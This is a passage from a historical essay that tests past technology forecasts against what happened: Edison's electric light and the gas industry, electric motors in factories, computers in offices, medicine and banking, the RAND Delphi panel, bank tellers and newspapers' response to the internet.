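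A short calculation shows when an argument like this works. Suppose a generator supplies a voltage E, and the generator and its wires have a resistance r. Connect n lamps side by side across the wires, each with a resistance R. Together the lamps have a resistance of R/n, so the total current is E/(r + R/n). Each lamp gets one nth of that, or E/(nr + R). Its power is the square of this current times R:

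power per lamp = E²R / (nr + R)²

If nr is much larger than R, R hardly affects the denominator, and the power per lamp falls with the square of n. If R is much larger than nr, each lamp gets about E²/R, however many lamps there are. So the outcome depends on how a lamp's resistance compares with the supply's.

Here is what happens with a supply of 100 volts and a supply resistance of 0.1 ohms:

| Resistance of each lamp | Power per lamp with 1 lamp | Power per lamp with 100 lamps | Fall | Share of all power lost in generator and wires with 100 lamps |
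|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 8,264 watts | 83 watts | 99% | 91% |
| 100 ohms | 99.8 watts | 83 watts | 17% | 9% |

With a hundred lamps connected, the 1-ohm and 100-ohm lamps happen to get the same power. But the 1-ohm lamps draw ten times as much current, 909 amperes against 91, and nearly all the energy in their circuit heats the generator and wires. Preece complained that an electric street lamp wasted at least as much energy along the street as it used to make light. That would be true only of the 1-ohm lamps. A glowing filament dims faster than its power falls, so customers would notice a 17% fall in power, but an engineer could fix that with thicker wires or a slightly higher voltage.

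So Preece was roughly right about lamps with a low resistance, though his cube was too pessimistic even for those, because the formula never gives a fall steeper than the square. Arc lamps had a low resistance, as did an early lamp by the English inventor Joseph Swan. According to van der Kooij, the thick carbon rod in Swan's lamp used too much power. Preece's mistake was to assume a low-resistance lamp. Edison used a thin carbon thread with a high resistance, in a glass bulb with the air pumped out.

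Paget Higgs, who also wrote about electric lighting, objected that dividing a current indefinitely would break the law of conservation of energy. The objection would hold if the total power stayed the same, but the power can increase. At a fixed voltage, whenever someone switches on another lamp, the generator supplies more current and the steam engine burns more coal. In the 100-ohm example, going from one lamp to a hundred raises the total load from about 100 watts to about 9,100.

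*The Spectator* reported that the *Times* correspondent who visited Edison's laboratory around the end of 1879 saw an engine that powered eight lamps per horsepower. One horsepower is 746 watts, so each lamp used at most about 93 watts. That is close to the figure for the 100-ohm lamp in the table and far from the figure for the 1-ohm lamp.

Gas shares fell by nearly 10% that week. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* described shareholders as behaving more sensibly than in 1878, because they were waiting to see the light for themselves. But shares initially fell by about as much in both scares, even though Edison had a working lamp only in the second. Investors were apparently reacting to his name as much as to the evidence.

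Some engineers were still unimpressed. The journal *The Engineer* joked that the real Edison could not be responsible for what the Edison in the newspapers said and did. The Engineer's *January 1880* recounts that Swan pointed out he had tried a carbon horseshoe himself about fifteen years earlier. People who knew the field recognised the parts of Edison's lamp and remembered that earlier versions had failed. One change was a much better vacuum pump, available from 1865, which made it possible to create a high vacuum that kept the carbon from burning away.

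Preece changed his mind. Edison's company later put on a large display at the Crystal Palace in London, and three hundred members of the Gas Institute came to see it. Preece told the Royal Society of Arts that perhaps nobody had been "severer" about Edison's promises than he had, but that he now believed Edison had solved the problem. According to *Introduction Of The Edison Electric Light* (2013), he said he was glad to announce it.

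### Gas light lasted for decades

In February 1892, more than thirteen years after the first scare, the Liverpool Mercury reported a cheerful speech on behalf of a gas company. The speaker counted 2,600 users of electric light in the company's district, less than 1.25% of the number of its own customers. The company had gained more customers than that in a single quarter. He called electric light a luxury for people who did not much care about the cost, and thought there was plenty of room for both gas and electric light.

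Edison's side was badly wrong about price. In 1878 newspapers reported that his light would cost a twentieth as much as gas, and in 1880 they reported a fortieth. More than a decade later, electric light in Britain still cost more than gas, and customers also had to pay for the wiring. Gordon adds that people were afraid of shocks, fires and power failures. A gas manager who ignored electricity when predicting the cost of lighting a house would have been far more accurate than anyone who relied on the news from Edison's laboratory.

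The gas men were partly lucky, though. In 1882, Parliament passed a law that let a local authority buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, paying only for the value of its land, buildings and equipment, and nothing for future profits. Gordon thought that this scared off investors. He was hardly neutral, but it is easy to see why someone would hesitate to spend years building up a business on those terms. A speculative boom in electric lighting companies had also just ended badly. The New York gas men had not predicted any of this. They had wrongly said that the lamp would not work well enough.

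Preece's more modest forecast, that gas light could become much brighter and whiter, proved correct. In the 1880s the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the gas mantle, a mesh that glows white in a flame and gives several times as much light from the same amount of gas. Most British homes had no electricity at the end of the 1920s, and a few London streets still have gas lamps.

The gas men's forecasts were therefore more useful for short-term decisions than for long-term ones. They gave good advice to an investor deciding whether to sell in October 1878, and a no-change forecast would have been about right for the gas business over the next ten years. But a young man choosing a career in gas lighting, or a company planning works that would last fifty years, needed to know whether electricity could ever replace gas in the home. The gas men and the most prominent electrical engineer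 who agreed with them were wrong about that.

### Factory engineers began with the coal bill

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machinery. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. By estimates from the time, turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time to describe how electric motors replaced this system.

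At first, electric motors replaced only the engine, leaving a factory's shafts and belts in place. In 1895, one large motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the shafts for 1,200 looms, and another turned the shafts for 500. Most engineers in the early 1890s saw electricity as a good way to bring a mill power from a distant river or coal depot. They were also right that a large on-site steam engine was usually cheaper for a big factory, because electricity in large amounts was still expensive or unavailable.

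The next arrangement was group drive, in which each group of machines had a short shaft and its own motor. The engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended it in 1891. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops, and could stop the shafts in any shop that was not busy. In 1893 a General Electric salesman, S. B. Paine, offered a South Carolina textile mill a group system with 17 motors. He proposed hanging them from the ceiling to save floor space, and using a type that did not make sparks, since the air was full of lint. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

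The last arrangement was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. During the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines because it often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. The machines in a group rarely need full power at once, so they can share a fairly small motor, but a motor that drives a single machine has to be big enough for that machine's heaviest work.

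Salesmen promoted electric power mostly as a way to save coal. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, a motor manufacturer, recalled that many factories had bought electric power because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20–60%. Group drive typically saved 20–25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so these savings lowered total costs by about 0.1–0.75%. Even a 60% saving at a factory where fuel was 3% of costs would have lowered total costs by only 1.8%.

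### Some practitioners saw the larger gain early

The bigger benefit was higher output. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. If output rises by 20% and those costs stay the same, the cost per unit, excluding materials, falls by about 17%. Even if materials were half of the total cost, that saving would be more than ten times the best typical saving on coal.

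Crocker had a commercial interest in electric motors, since he had co-founded Crocker-Wheeler, and the reports probably came disproportionately from satisfied customers. But a factory with individual motors could produce more for several plain reasons. Without the shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, run cranes overhead and let in more daylight. Machines ran at a steadier speed because belts no longer slipped, and a worker could change the speed without walking away to shift a belt. A growing company could also add a new wing without redesigning its whole system of shafts.

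Engineers had been arguing about whether electric motors would take more power or less. In 1895, Oberlin Smith, an engineer who manufactured metal presses, told a meeting of electrical engineers that this was "a point of very little importance" next to the motors' other advantages, even if the difference was 5, 10 or 20%. Another speaker at the meeting expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials, because workers wasted so much time getting heavy pieces in and out of machines. By 1912, an article on electrifying workshops treated the value of clear space for cranes as too obvious to discuss.

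Samuel Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, went further than Smith, saying he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. But Baldwin had already installed its motors by the time Crocker reported this remark in 1901, so Vauclain was describing experience, and Smith's remark is the better example of foresight. Both men ran factories and knew what slowed the work down, while someone who sold or designed motors might know only how much power they used.

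By 1904, most observers had come to think that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large tools. The engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would "soon" have them too. Dunn was right about the outcome, but unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War and spread widely in the 1920s.

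F. B. Duncan, another engineer, gave a more useful forecast that year. He said there would be no lasting progress until manufacturers designed the motor and the machine tool for each other. At the time, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Group drive had defenders for a long time. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric, which would have sold more motors under unit drive, told an exhibition audience that it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the operating conditions. He added that individual motors seemed to predominate in new installations. Defending group drive was hardly a failure of foresight, since it was usually cheaper to install and textbooks of 1928 still listed many situations that justified it. One shoe factory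 in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

These opinions can't be turned into a success rate, because Devine chose them to describe a change that happened. Devine also points out that people who argued for unit drive at technical meetings were probably well ahead of ordinary practice. Factory owners who never went to such meetings or thought about motors left no forecasts to score.

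### The gains took until the 1920s to appear

If Crocker was right in 1901, one might expect American factories to have become more productive soon afterwards. Devine's figures show a long wait:

| Decade | Electric motors' share of power for machinery at the end | Growth in output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 72% |

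The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when he compared it with the wait for computers to raise productivity. He argued that owners often had good reason to keep a factory that still worked, even if a new one designed around electricity would have been better. By his account, a manufacturer could know exactly what electricity would eventually do and still sensibly wait. Many owners added motors to buildings designed for shafts, so they paid for the new system but got only some of its benefits. The full gains came once companies had built new plants and architects, engineers and managers had learned how to lay them out.

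Devine's evidence fits this well. Few manufacturers were willing to write off equipment early, and electricity companies found it easier to sell to firms that were putting up new buildings. Output per unit of capital fell by about 30% between 1899 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years. Cheap purchased electricity also came late. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the power for their motors, but by 1919 they were buying 57% of it from electricity companies, whose large steam turbines had lowered the cost.

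But motors are probably not the whole explanation. Even if every factory in the country had gained 30% in the 1920s, the top of Crocker's usual range, that would be less than half of the 72% in the table. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine's longer version of the study from 1982, also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's view that large companies run by salaried managers became much better at coordinating production in these years. In the early 1920s, for example, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by controlling its own mines, ships and rail freight. An engineer comparing motors with shafts in 1895 had no reason to think about those.

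## Did managers, bankers, doctors and librarians foresee what computers would do?

People who forecast the effects of computers between the 1950s and the 1970s usually expected too much, whereas most factory engineers in the early 1890s had expected too little of electric motors. The computer forecasters often named the right tasks, but they expected computers to take over those tasks decades earlier than they did, and jobs to disappear along with them. Well-known forecasts like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, but most have a date and an outcome that anyone can check.

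### Fewer middle managers by the 1980s

In late 1958, when large American companies were installing their first computers, the business professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in *Harvard Business Review* what management would look like in the 1980s. They expected computers and mathematical decision methods to reduce the number of middle managers, large companies to become more centralised, and top managers to do more of the planning. The trend at the time was to give lower levels more say.

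Others went much further and said middle management would be gone by 1980. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built some of the first artificial intelligence programs, wrote in 1958 that computers were about to reach the core of a manager's work, judgement and intuition. Neither prediction came true in the next few decades.

Leavitt and Whisler's own forecast is harder to judge. For almost 25 years, little evidence supported it. Then, from the early 1980s, nearly all the thousand largest American companies claimed to have cut staff, and many people credited computers. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* calls the 1958 article remarkably prescient. But *Middle Management Downsizing* points out that earlier research had linked computers with more middle managers, and that thirty years of studies had given inconsistent results. A deep recession and a wave of takeovers would have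 led companies to cut managers in the 1980s even without computers.

Some of the confusion comes from whether people count managers relative to a company's size or in total. The Butler Cox Foundation (1987), a research service run by a London computing consultancy, described how a retailer could use computers to run many more stores without a proportionate increase in middle managers. Leavitt and Whisler look right if we count that retailer's managers per store, but they may look wrong if we count all its managers, since a growing chain could end up with more of them.

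### William Schwartz checks his own forecast

Doctors had reasons to expect a lot from computers. *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a history in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes an early belief that diagnosis could be defined completely enough for a machine to do it. Robert Ledley at Georgetown and Lee Lusted at Rochester applied Bayesian logic to diagnosis, combining how common each disease is with how often it causes each symptom.

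Computer diagnosis worked well on narrow problems. In Leeds in the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues tried a diagnostic program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program was right for 92% of them, compared with 80% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

In December 1970, the physician William Schwartz forecast in *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970) that computers would have their main effect by supplementing doctors' intellectual work and, in some cases, "largely replacing" it. He expected them to take on this role by 2000.

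Unusually, Schwartz publicly revisited the forecast about halfway through the period it covered. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors. Early mathematical methods had been of little use outside very narrow areas, so in the 1970s researchers began to study how experienced doctors think.

One group wrote doctors' knowledge as hundreds of separate if–then rules. Systems built this way did well at finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does little harm, but internal medicine was too broad for them. Each new rule could also interfere with the old ones in ways its author had not expected.

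Another group wrote programs that matched a patient's symptoms against stored profiles of diseases. One treated all diseases as competing explanations, so it did badly when a patient had two at once. INTERNIST could handle several diseases, but programs of this kind could not follow an illness as it changed, or explain their conclusions. By the 1980s researchers were building programs that reasoned from causes to effects, as doctors do in hard cases. When these programs examined every case in detail, they were too slow to be practical, even on the fastest machines.

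Schwartz's colleagues had learned to diagnose by practising medicine, but they could not describe how they did it precisely enough for a programmer to copy. Their case shows that someone can do a job expertly and still misjudge how hard it is to automate. It doesn't prove that doctors were worse placed to forecast than outsiders, who might have missed the difficulty too.

Schwartz and his co-authors then made the more modest forecast that it was still possible a range of programs would greatly assist doctors by 2000, but highly unlikely this would happen much sooner. They were right that it wouldn't happen sooner, but even 2000 was too optimistic. Few doctors used a diagnostic program that year, and even in 2008 fewer than one in ten American hospitals had a basic electronic records system. Programs that could discuss a wide range of difficult cases in ordinary language arrived in the 2020s.

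### Checks, office files and library shelves

Replacing paper should have been easier for computers than diagnosing patients, since computers are best at storing and sending records. In the mid-1960s, American banks were struggling with a fast-growing volume of checks. Some bankers and the Federal Reserve governor George Mitchell began to talk about a "checkless society" in which computers would move money directly between accounts.

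The number of checks Americans wrote kept growing for about thirty more years and peaked at nearly 50 billion a year in the mid-1990s. Electronic payments overtook checks only in 2003, and Americans still wrote about 11 billion checks in 2021. The bankers had understood the technology and their own costs, but their customers usually paid little or nothing to write a check and had a few days before the money left their accounts. Electronic payments also required the bank, the shop and the customer to adopt the same system.

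In June 1975, *BusinessWeek* published two forecasts about the office together. George Pake ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where engineers had already built an early personal computer. He said that by 1995 he would use a screen and keyboard on his desk to call up documents and read his mail, and that he did not know how much printed paper he would want. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected business use of paper for records and letters to be falling by 1980, and most record-keeping to be electronic by 1990.

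Pake's description closely fits an ordinary office of 1995. He was describing a working machine that his own laboratory had built, and he was vague about the one thing that depended on other people's habits. Giuliano's first date was wrong by about twenty years. World consumption of office paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, because computers made documents easier to produce and people printed them on cheap printers. US consumption started to fall only in the early 2000s.

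The people selling office machines also misjudged where the savings would come from. In 1977 the Butler Cox Foundation noted that suppliers of word processors mostly promised more productive typists and secretaries, whose pay was a small part of an office's costs. Salesmen of electric motors had made the same kind of pitch when they promised to cut a factory's coal bill.

F. W. Lancaster, a professor of library science at the University of Illinois, foresaw what computers would do better than most. In 1978 he accused his profession of being short-sighted about the library of the future. He thought that many kinds of publication, perhaps most, would eventually stop appearing on paper. Authors would type at a terminal and send their work over telephone lines, and readers would store it, index it and add notes without printing anything.

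This is close to what happened with scientific journals. Publishers began moving them online in the mid-1990s, and most were available there by the mid-2000s. Lancaster's reasoning was weaker for books people read for pleasure, and printed books still outsell electronic ones. The United States still has about 9,000 public library systems. So the librarians he criticised were wrong about journals, but right to expect that people would still want library buildings with books in them.

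### The RAND panel on automation

RAND's 1964 Delphi survey covered many trades at once. Its organisers, Gordon and Helmer, asked a panel on automation to suggest major developments and then to say when each had an even chance of happening. About fifteen panel members answered each questionnaire. Just over half of the survey's respondents worked for RAND or advised it, so the answers reflect researchers' views more than those of clerks or office managers.

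The table gives some of the panel's median dates. Gordon and Helmer list the developments by date, and each range comes from the item's place in that list.

| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers track all aircraft and predict their paths | 1974 | American control centres had computerised radar tracking by the mid-1970s, though not for every aircraft |
| Direct links from stores to banks, to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Card terminals spread in the 1980s, debit cards in the 1990s |
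| Automation of office work displaces 25% of the current workforce | 1974–1979 | The number of American clerical workers grew |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Free but clumsy in the late 1990s, mostly fluent by the late 2010s |
| Widespread automatic decisions by computers in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Computers took over routine decisions about stock and credit, but people still made the plans |
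| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Common for heart tracings by the 1980s, but not for illness in general until the 2020s |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | In 2023 ChatGPT scored 155 on the verbal part of a standard test |
| Newspapers printed in the home | 1990–2010 | Newspapers went online in the mid-1990s, and people read them on screens |

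The panel was most accurate where engineers were already working on a well-defined system, such as air traffic control. Its forecasts were usually decades too early for tasks that required language or judgement. RAND counts automatic translators among the survey's successes, but translators that produced correct grammar arrived about forty years later than the panel predicted.

Repeated questioning narrowed the panel's answers but did not make them more accurate. The IQ question was originally about computers becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth". After Gordon and Helmer reworded it, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. When they clarified the wording and asked again, the range narrowed to 1984–2000. If ChatGPT's score in 2023 counts, only the earlier, wider range included the correct year.

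Almost all the panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe ones. They rated creating new types of employment highest among these measures. Gordon and Helmer thought that only the ablest people might be needed to run the new economy, and that earning a living might become "a privilege".

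Employment in the United States instead rose from about 69 million people in 1964 to about 105 million in 1984. The panel had expected computers to displace clerical workers first, but these workers made up a larger share of the workforce in 1980 than in 1960.

Baudin (2020), a manufacturing consultant, reproduces an old Delphi-type survey in which experts similarly expected a central computer to be running complete factories by 1985. Baudin thinks the survey puts today's claims about automated factories in perspective.

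### Why cash machines did not get rid of bank tellers

The RAND panel's mistake about offices becomes clearer with a distinction from Porter (1987), in *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*. A new machine lets each worker do more, which reduces the number of workers needed. It also makes the work cheaper or better, so people may ask for more of it. In other words,

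jobs = total amount of work / amount each worker does

If each worker does 30% more and total work grows by 40%, jobs rise by about 8% (1.4/1.3 = 1.08). Porter's own Delphi forecast, which took both factors into account, was for modest declines in the office work required. Clerical workers' share of American jobs did fall slowly from the mid-1980s, so Porter's forecast was much closer than the RAND panel's 25%.

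Bank tellers are the best-known example. Barclays installed a cash machine in London in 1967, and American banks had them from 1969. Banks expected to need fewer tellers, because handing out cash took up much of a teller's day. But the number of tellers in the United States rose from roughly half a million in 1980 to about 600,000 in 2007, when the country also had several hundred thousand cash machines.

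The economist James Bessen made this puzzle widely known in 2015. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from about 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes suggest that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs. Tellers also spent more time selling loans and accounts, which gave banks another reason to keep them.

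Cash machines may be only part of the reason for the new branches. In the same period, states and then Congress removed limits on where banks could open branches. If those limits had stayed, the machines might have cut teller numbers much as the banks had expected.

The decline came later and had a different cause. From about 2010, customers could deposit a check by photographing it with a phone, and many stopped visiting their branch. American banks have closed roughly a fifth of their branches since 2009, and by 2023 only about 350,000 tellers were left. Someone who said in 1970 that machines would eventually replace many tellers was right, but this took about forty years to happen, so a young teller who quit because of that forecast would have given up most of a career.

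### Official projections of jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment projections for hundreds of occupations, usually about ten years ahead. Its analysts overestimated the number of bank tellers in some projections and underestimated it in others.

| Published | Tellers at the start | Projection | Actual number | Error of the projection | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
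| 1995 | 560,000 in 1994 | 410,000 in 2005 | 600,000 | 32% | 7% |
| 2007 | 610,000 in 2006 | 690,000 in 2016 | 500,000 | 38% | 22% |

In 1995 the analysts knew about cash machines and expected them to reduce teller jobs, as bankers had long expected. By 2007 the analysts had seen that teller jobs had persisted despite the machines, and they projected growth a few months after the first iPhone came out. Teller employment began to decline soon afterward. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate both times.

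These errors were larger than usual. The Bureau checked its projections for 1975 and 1980 and found an average error of a little over 20% per occupation, with larger errors for small occupations than for large ones. The checks don't sort occupations by how much computers affected them, and tellers are a famous case, so this evidence can't show that computers generally made the Bureau's errors worse.

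Projections for typists suggest that experts sometimes foresaw what computers would do, and that their errors could go in either direction. The 1995 projections showed the number of typists and word processors falling by a third, from about 650,000 to about 430,000 in 2005. By 2004 there were only about 190,000, though a change in job categories explains some of the difference. Offices were producing more typed documents than ever, but once managers had computers on their desks, they typed most of their letters themselves.

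## Did newspapers, record companies and travel agents foresee the internet?

According to Pew Research Center, Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew Internet & American Life Project, proposed in mid-2001 that Elon University in North Carolina do for the internet what Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone. Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* describes an early result, a collection of 244 published predictions. Nearly all date from 1993 to 1995, when the first popular web browsers appeared.

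Book, Frontani and a group of students searched a news database for articles that mentioned the internet or the "information superhighway" along with words like "predict" and "forecast". They relied most on *The New York Times* and *Wired*, a magazine founded in 1993, but also used other newspapers, *Time*, *Newsweek* and a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT.

This method finds people whom editors wanted to publish. Most had a stake in the new network, and *Wired* often hired experts to write about their own work. A travel agent with an opinion about the web had almost no chance of being included. Elon University's later, larger *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* has more than 4,200 statements by 1,000 people, but it also draws on what the media published at the time.

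Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions, because they found most of them too vague. They also tried to sort the forecasters into academics, industry experts, engineers and journalists, but gave up because so many people fitted more than one group. Their conclusion that the successful predictions far outweigh the omissions is therefore an impression rather than a count, and their study can't show who forecast best.

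Some of the dates need checking too. One economist in the collection warns of a bubble in internet shares that might end in a crash. The article is dated October 4, 1995, which would make the warning remarkably early, but it is probably from October 4, 1999, five months before the crash. *Time* dated its issues on Mondays, and October 4 was a Monday in 1999 but a Wednesday in 1995.

A few predictions have a number and a date, so anyone can grade them:

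| Prediction | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million American users by the end of the decade | Vinton Cerf, internet engineer, 1992 | About 100 million in 1999 |
| 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade | Cerf, 1994 | Passed around the start of 2000 |
| One billion users by 2000 | Negroponte, 1995 | Reached about 2005 |
| 10% of people banking from home by the mid-1990s | John Russell, banker, 1990 | Reached around 2000 |
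| 5% of retail sales online by the end of the decade | Dave Chalk, industry expert, 1995 | Under 1% in the US in 1999, 5% about 2012 |

Cerf, who helped build the internet, made the most accurate forecast. The internet had perhaps 25 million users in 1994, and the number was roughly doubling every year. Five more doublings would have produced 800 million users by the end of 1999, so Negroponte's forecast of a billion is close to a simple extrapolation of that trend. Cerf correctly expected growth to slow.

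The undated predictions about particular trades were fairly accurate about what people would be able to do. Negroponte said email interviews would become a standard tool for journalists, which they did. The novelist Michael Crichton wanted software to assemble a front page around his interests, and news apps now do this. All five statements about banking come from one newspaper article of November 1990, before the web existed. It correctly predicted that people would use banks without branches, wherever they lived. Adam Curry, a former MTV presenter, expected a "virtual record company" to send music straight to people's stereos and cut out the middleman. Music now arrives that way, but through new middlemen such as Spotify.

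Eighteen statements are about education. Those about access were right. Only 3% of classrooms in American public schools had an internet connection in 1994, and 77% had one by 2000. The writer Jacques Leslie also thought going online would thoroughly rearrange classrooms, but they changed much less than that. Another statement, by Daniel Max, says that there will be no teachers. Max was comparing the internet itself to a school, and by "teachers" he meant censors, editors and studio executives, so this was not a failed prediction about actual schools.

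Hardly any of these people worked in the trades they were describing, so finding out what newspaper publishers, record companies and travel agents expected means looking at what they said and did themselves.

### Newspapers saw the screens coming

Some newspaper people thought about electronic delivery long before the web. Roger Fidler, of the newspaper chain Knight Ridder, raised the idea in 1981 and got no response, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, Robert Ingle, the executive editor of the *San Jose Mercury News*, wrote a memo to Knight Ridder in 1990 in which he predicted a global information network with online communities and proposed an online service to protect the newspaper's business.

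The best-known forecast is a seven-page memo from Robert Kaiser, the managing editor of *The Washington Post*, to its publisher, Donald Graham. Kaiser drafted it in August 1992 on the flight home from a conference Apple organised in Japan. He wrote that the *Post* was swimming in an electronic sea where "we could eventually be devoured", and proposed that the paper start work on an electronic edition. *A vision into the future of newspapers* (Potts, 2014) quotes much of the memo.

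Kaiser was an expert on foreign affairs, not computers, and took his technical forecasts from people who built them. Apple's head of advanced technology had told the conference that by the end of the decade, cheap personal computers would hold a billion bits in memory, carry out a billion instructions a second and send a billion bits a second to other computers. Potts says this happened more or less on schedule. By 2000 a good computer could do all three, but the forecast was too early for the people who would read newspapers on these machines, because most homes still had dial-up connections of about 56,000 bits a second, nearly 18,000 times slower than forecast.

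Fidler had an even clearer picture of the device. By 1994 he was showing a video of a tablet on which a reader could watch clips or tap an advertisement. Kennedy, in *Roger Fidler predicted the future of news delivery*, points out that Fidler assumed people would download papers from publishers through something like a cable box, and would want a particular newspaper they trusted. He did not foresee that on the open web anyone could publish, and readers could find a hundred versions of the same story for free.

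Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, chairman of The New York Times Company, was less impressed. In May 1994 he told an audience in Kansas City that newspapers were "here to stay". *“Punch” Sulzberger speaks — from out of the past* (Fitzpatrick, 2010) reproduces the speech. Sulzberger thought the information superhighway would for a long time resemble a road in India, crowded and full of cows. He argued that people who buy a newspaper are buying an editor's judgement and the chance of finding something they would never have searched for.

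He had some evidence for his view. Knight Ridder had already lost a fortune on Viewtron, a service that sent news to home terminals in the 1980s, and other big companies had just announced ambitious electronic projects and then cancelled them. Sulzberger's company was also hedging with several small electronic projects, but it bet much more on print. It had just paid more than a billion dollars in stock for *The Boston Globe*, which it sold in 2013 for $70 million.

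### The money was in the small ads

Sulzberger's argument was about readers, but American newspapers earned more than three times as much from advertisers. The most profitable advertisements were often the classifieds, small paid notices for jobs, cars and homes. Someone selling a used car doesn't need an editor's judgement, and a computer can search a list much better than a person can search a page of tiny print.

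| Year | All newspaper advertising | Classified advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $34.1 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2000 | $48.7 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 2007 | $45.4 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2009 | $27.6 billion | about $6 billion |

The totals are from Pew Research Center's *Estimated advertising and circulation revenue of the newspaper industry*, and the classified figures are from the trade association, as Columbia Journalism Review and Poynter (2010) report them. Classifieds account for nearly two-thirds of the advertising revenue that newspapers lost between 2000 and 2009. By 2020, total advertising revenue had fallen to $9.6 billion. Sulzberger was less wrong about readers than about the business. Readers paid newspapers $10.5 billion in 2000 and $11.1 billion in 2020, although inflation cut the value of that revenue by about 30%.

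Some people in the newspaper trade foresaw the threat to classified advertising. Kaiser's memo proposed a second project besides the electronic newspaper, and Adweek's *New Brookings Essay Examines 'The Bad News About the News'* quotes its instruction to "Design the electronic classifieds now." By the late 1990s the trade press often discussed the threat. Early signs appeared on the West Coast, where people went online first. The Independent reported that job advertising at the *San Jose Mercury News* brought in 15% less in 1998 than the year before. But classified revenue across the country grew by 6.6% that year, according to *Newspaper Ad Spending on the Rise* (Cox, 1999), so a publisher in Ohio could reasonably have attributed San Jose's decline to local conditions.

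Industry analysts did quite well at first. *Nibbling on Newspapers' Bread and Butter* (Carlson, 1999) reports a forecast by the research firm Jupiter Communications that online competition would cost newspapers and other traditional sellers of classifieds $3.2 billion, or 13%, in 2003. That year newspapers took in $15.8 billion from classifieds, about 15% less than in 1999. Jupiter was a little lucky, since a recession caused much of the fall, but it had the direction and rough size right. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted in the same article expected "erosion" and thought newspapers might have to take business from their own print editions before others did.

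Erosion describes 1999 to 2006 well, but not the next three years, when classified revenue fell by nearly two-thirds. As late as March 2007, an official of the newspaper trade association pointed out that people had been forecasting the end of print classifieds for more than a decade. Classified revenue had fallen by only 2% the year before, according to MPR News' *Where are all the ad dollars going?* (2007), and newspaper companies owned CareerBuilder, the country's largest job site. These were grounds for optimism similar to those of the gas company speaker in 1892.

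As classified advertising collapsed, some specialists attributed the fall to the recession. In early 2009 the consultant Steven Ross wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that Craigslist, a website that carries most of its ads for free, was "a straw man" and that classifieds rose and fell with the economy. They had done so for decades, but this time the ads did not come back when the economy recovered.

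Most people did not foresee how little the same advertisement would be worth online, even if an editor in 1995 could imagine the newspaper still charging for classifieds on a screen. A website needs no printing press or delivery trucks, so a rival could charge very little for classifieds or, like Craigslist, nothing for most of them. The web also offered almost unlimited space for display advertising, which pushed down its price. According to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers*, annual print advertising revenue fell by $28.6 billion between 2003 and 2014, while online revenue rose by $2.3 billion, or about 8% of that loss.

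### Why foresight did not save *The Washington Post*

The *Post* took Kaiser's memo seriously. Potts, who covered technology for the paper, built a demonstration of an electronic newspaper over a weekend and soon had a new job developing it. The company created a digital division, opened its website in 1996 and eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars. It also joined other publishers in ventures to sell classifieds online. Yet the *Post* went from profits of more than $120 million a year in the late 1990s to a loss of more than $40 million in 2013, the year its owners sold it to Jeff Bezos.

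Potts blames cautious managers who believed that print profits would last for ever. Kaiser writes in Brookings' *The Bad News About the News* that a vice president of the company visited Google's founders in their garage in 1998, but nothing came of it. Google was then one of many start-ups, however, and a newspaper company that had backed them all would have lost most of those investments in the crash two years later, so the story shows bad luck at least as much as bad judgement.

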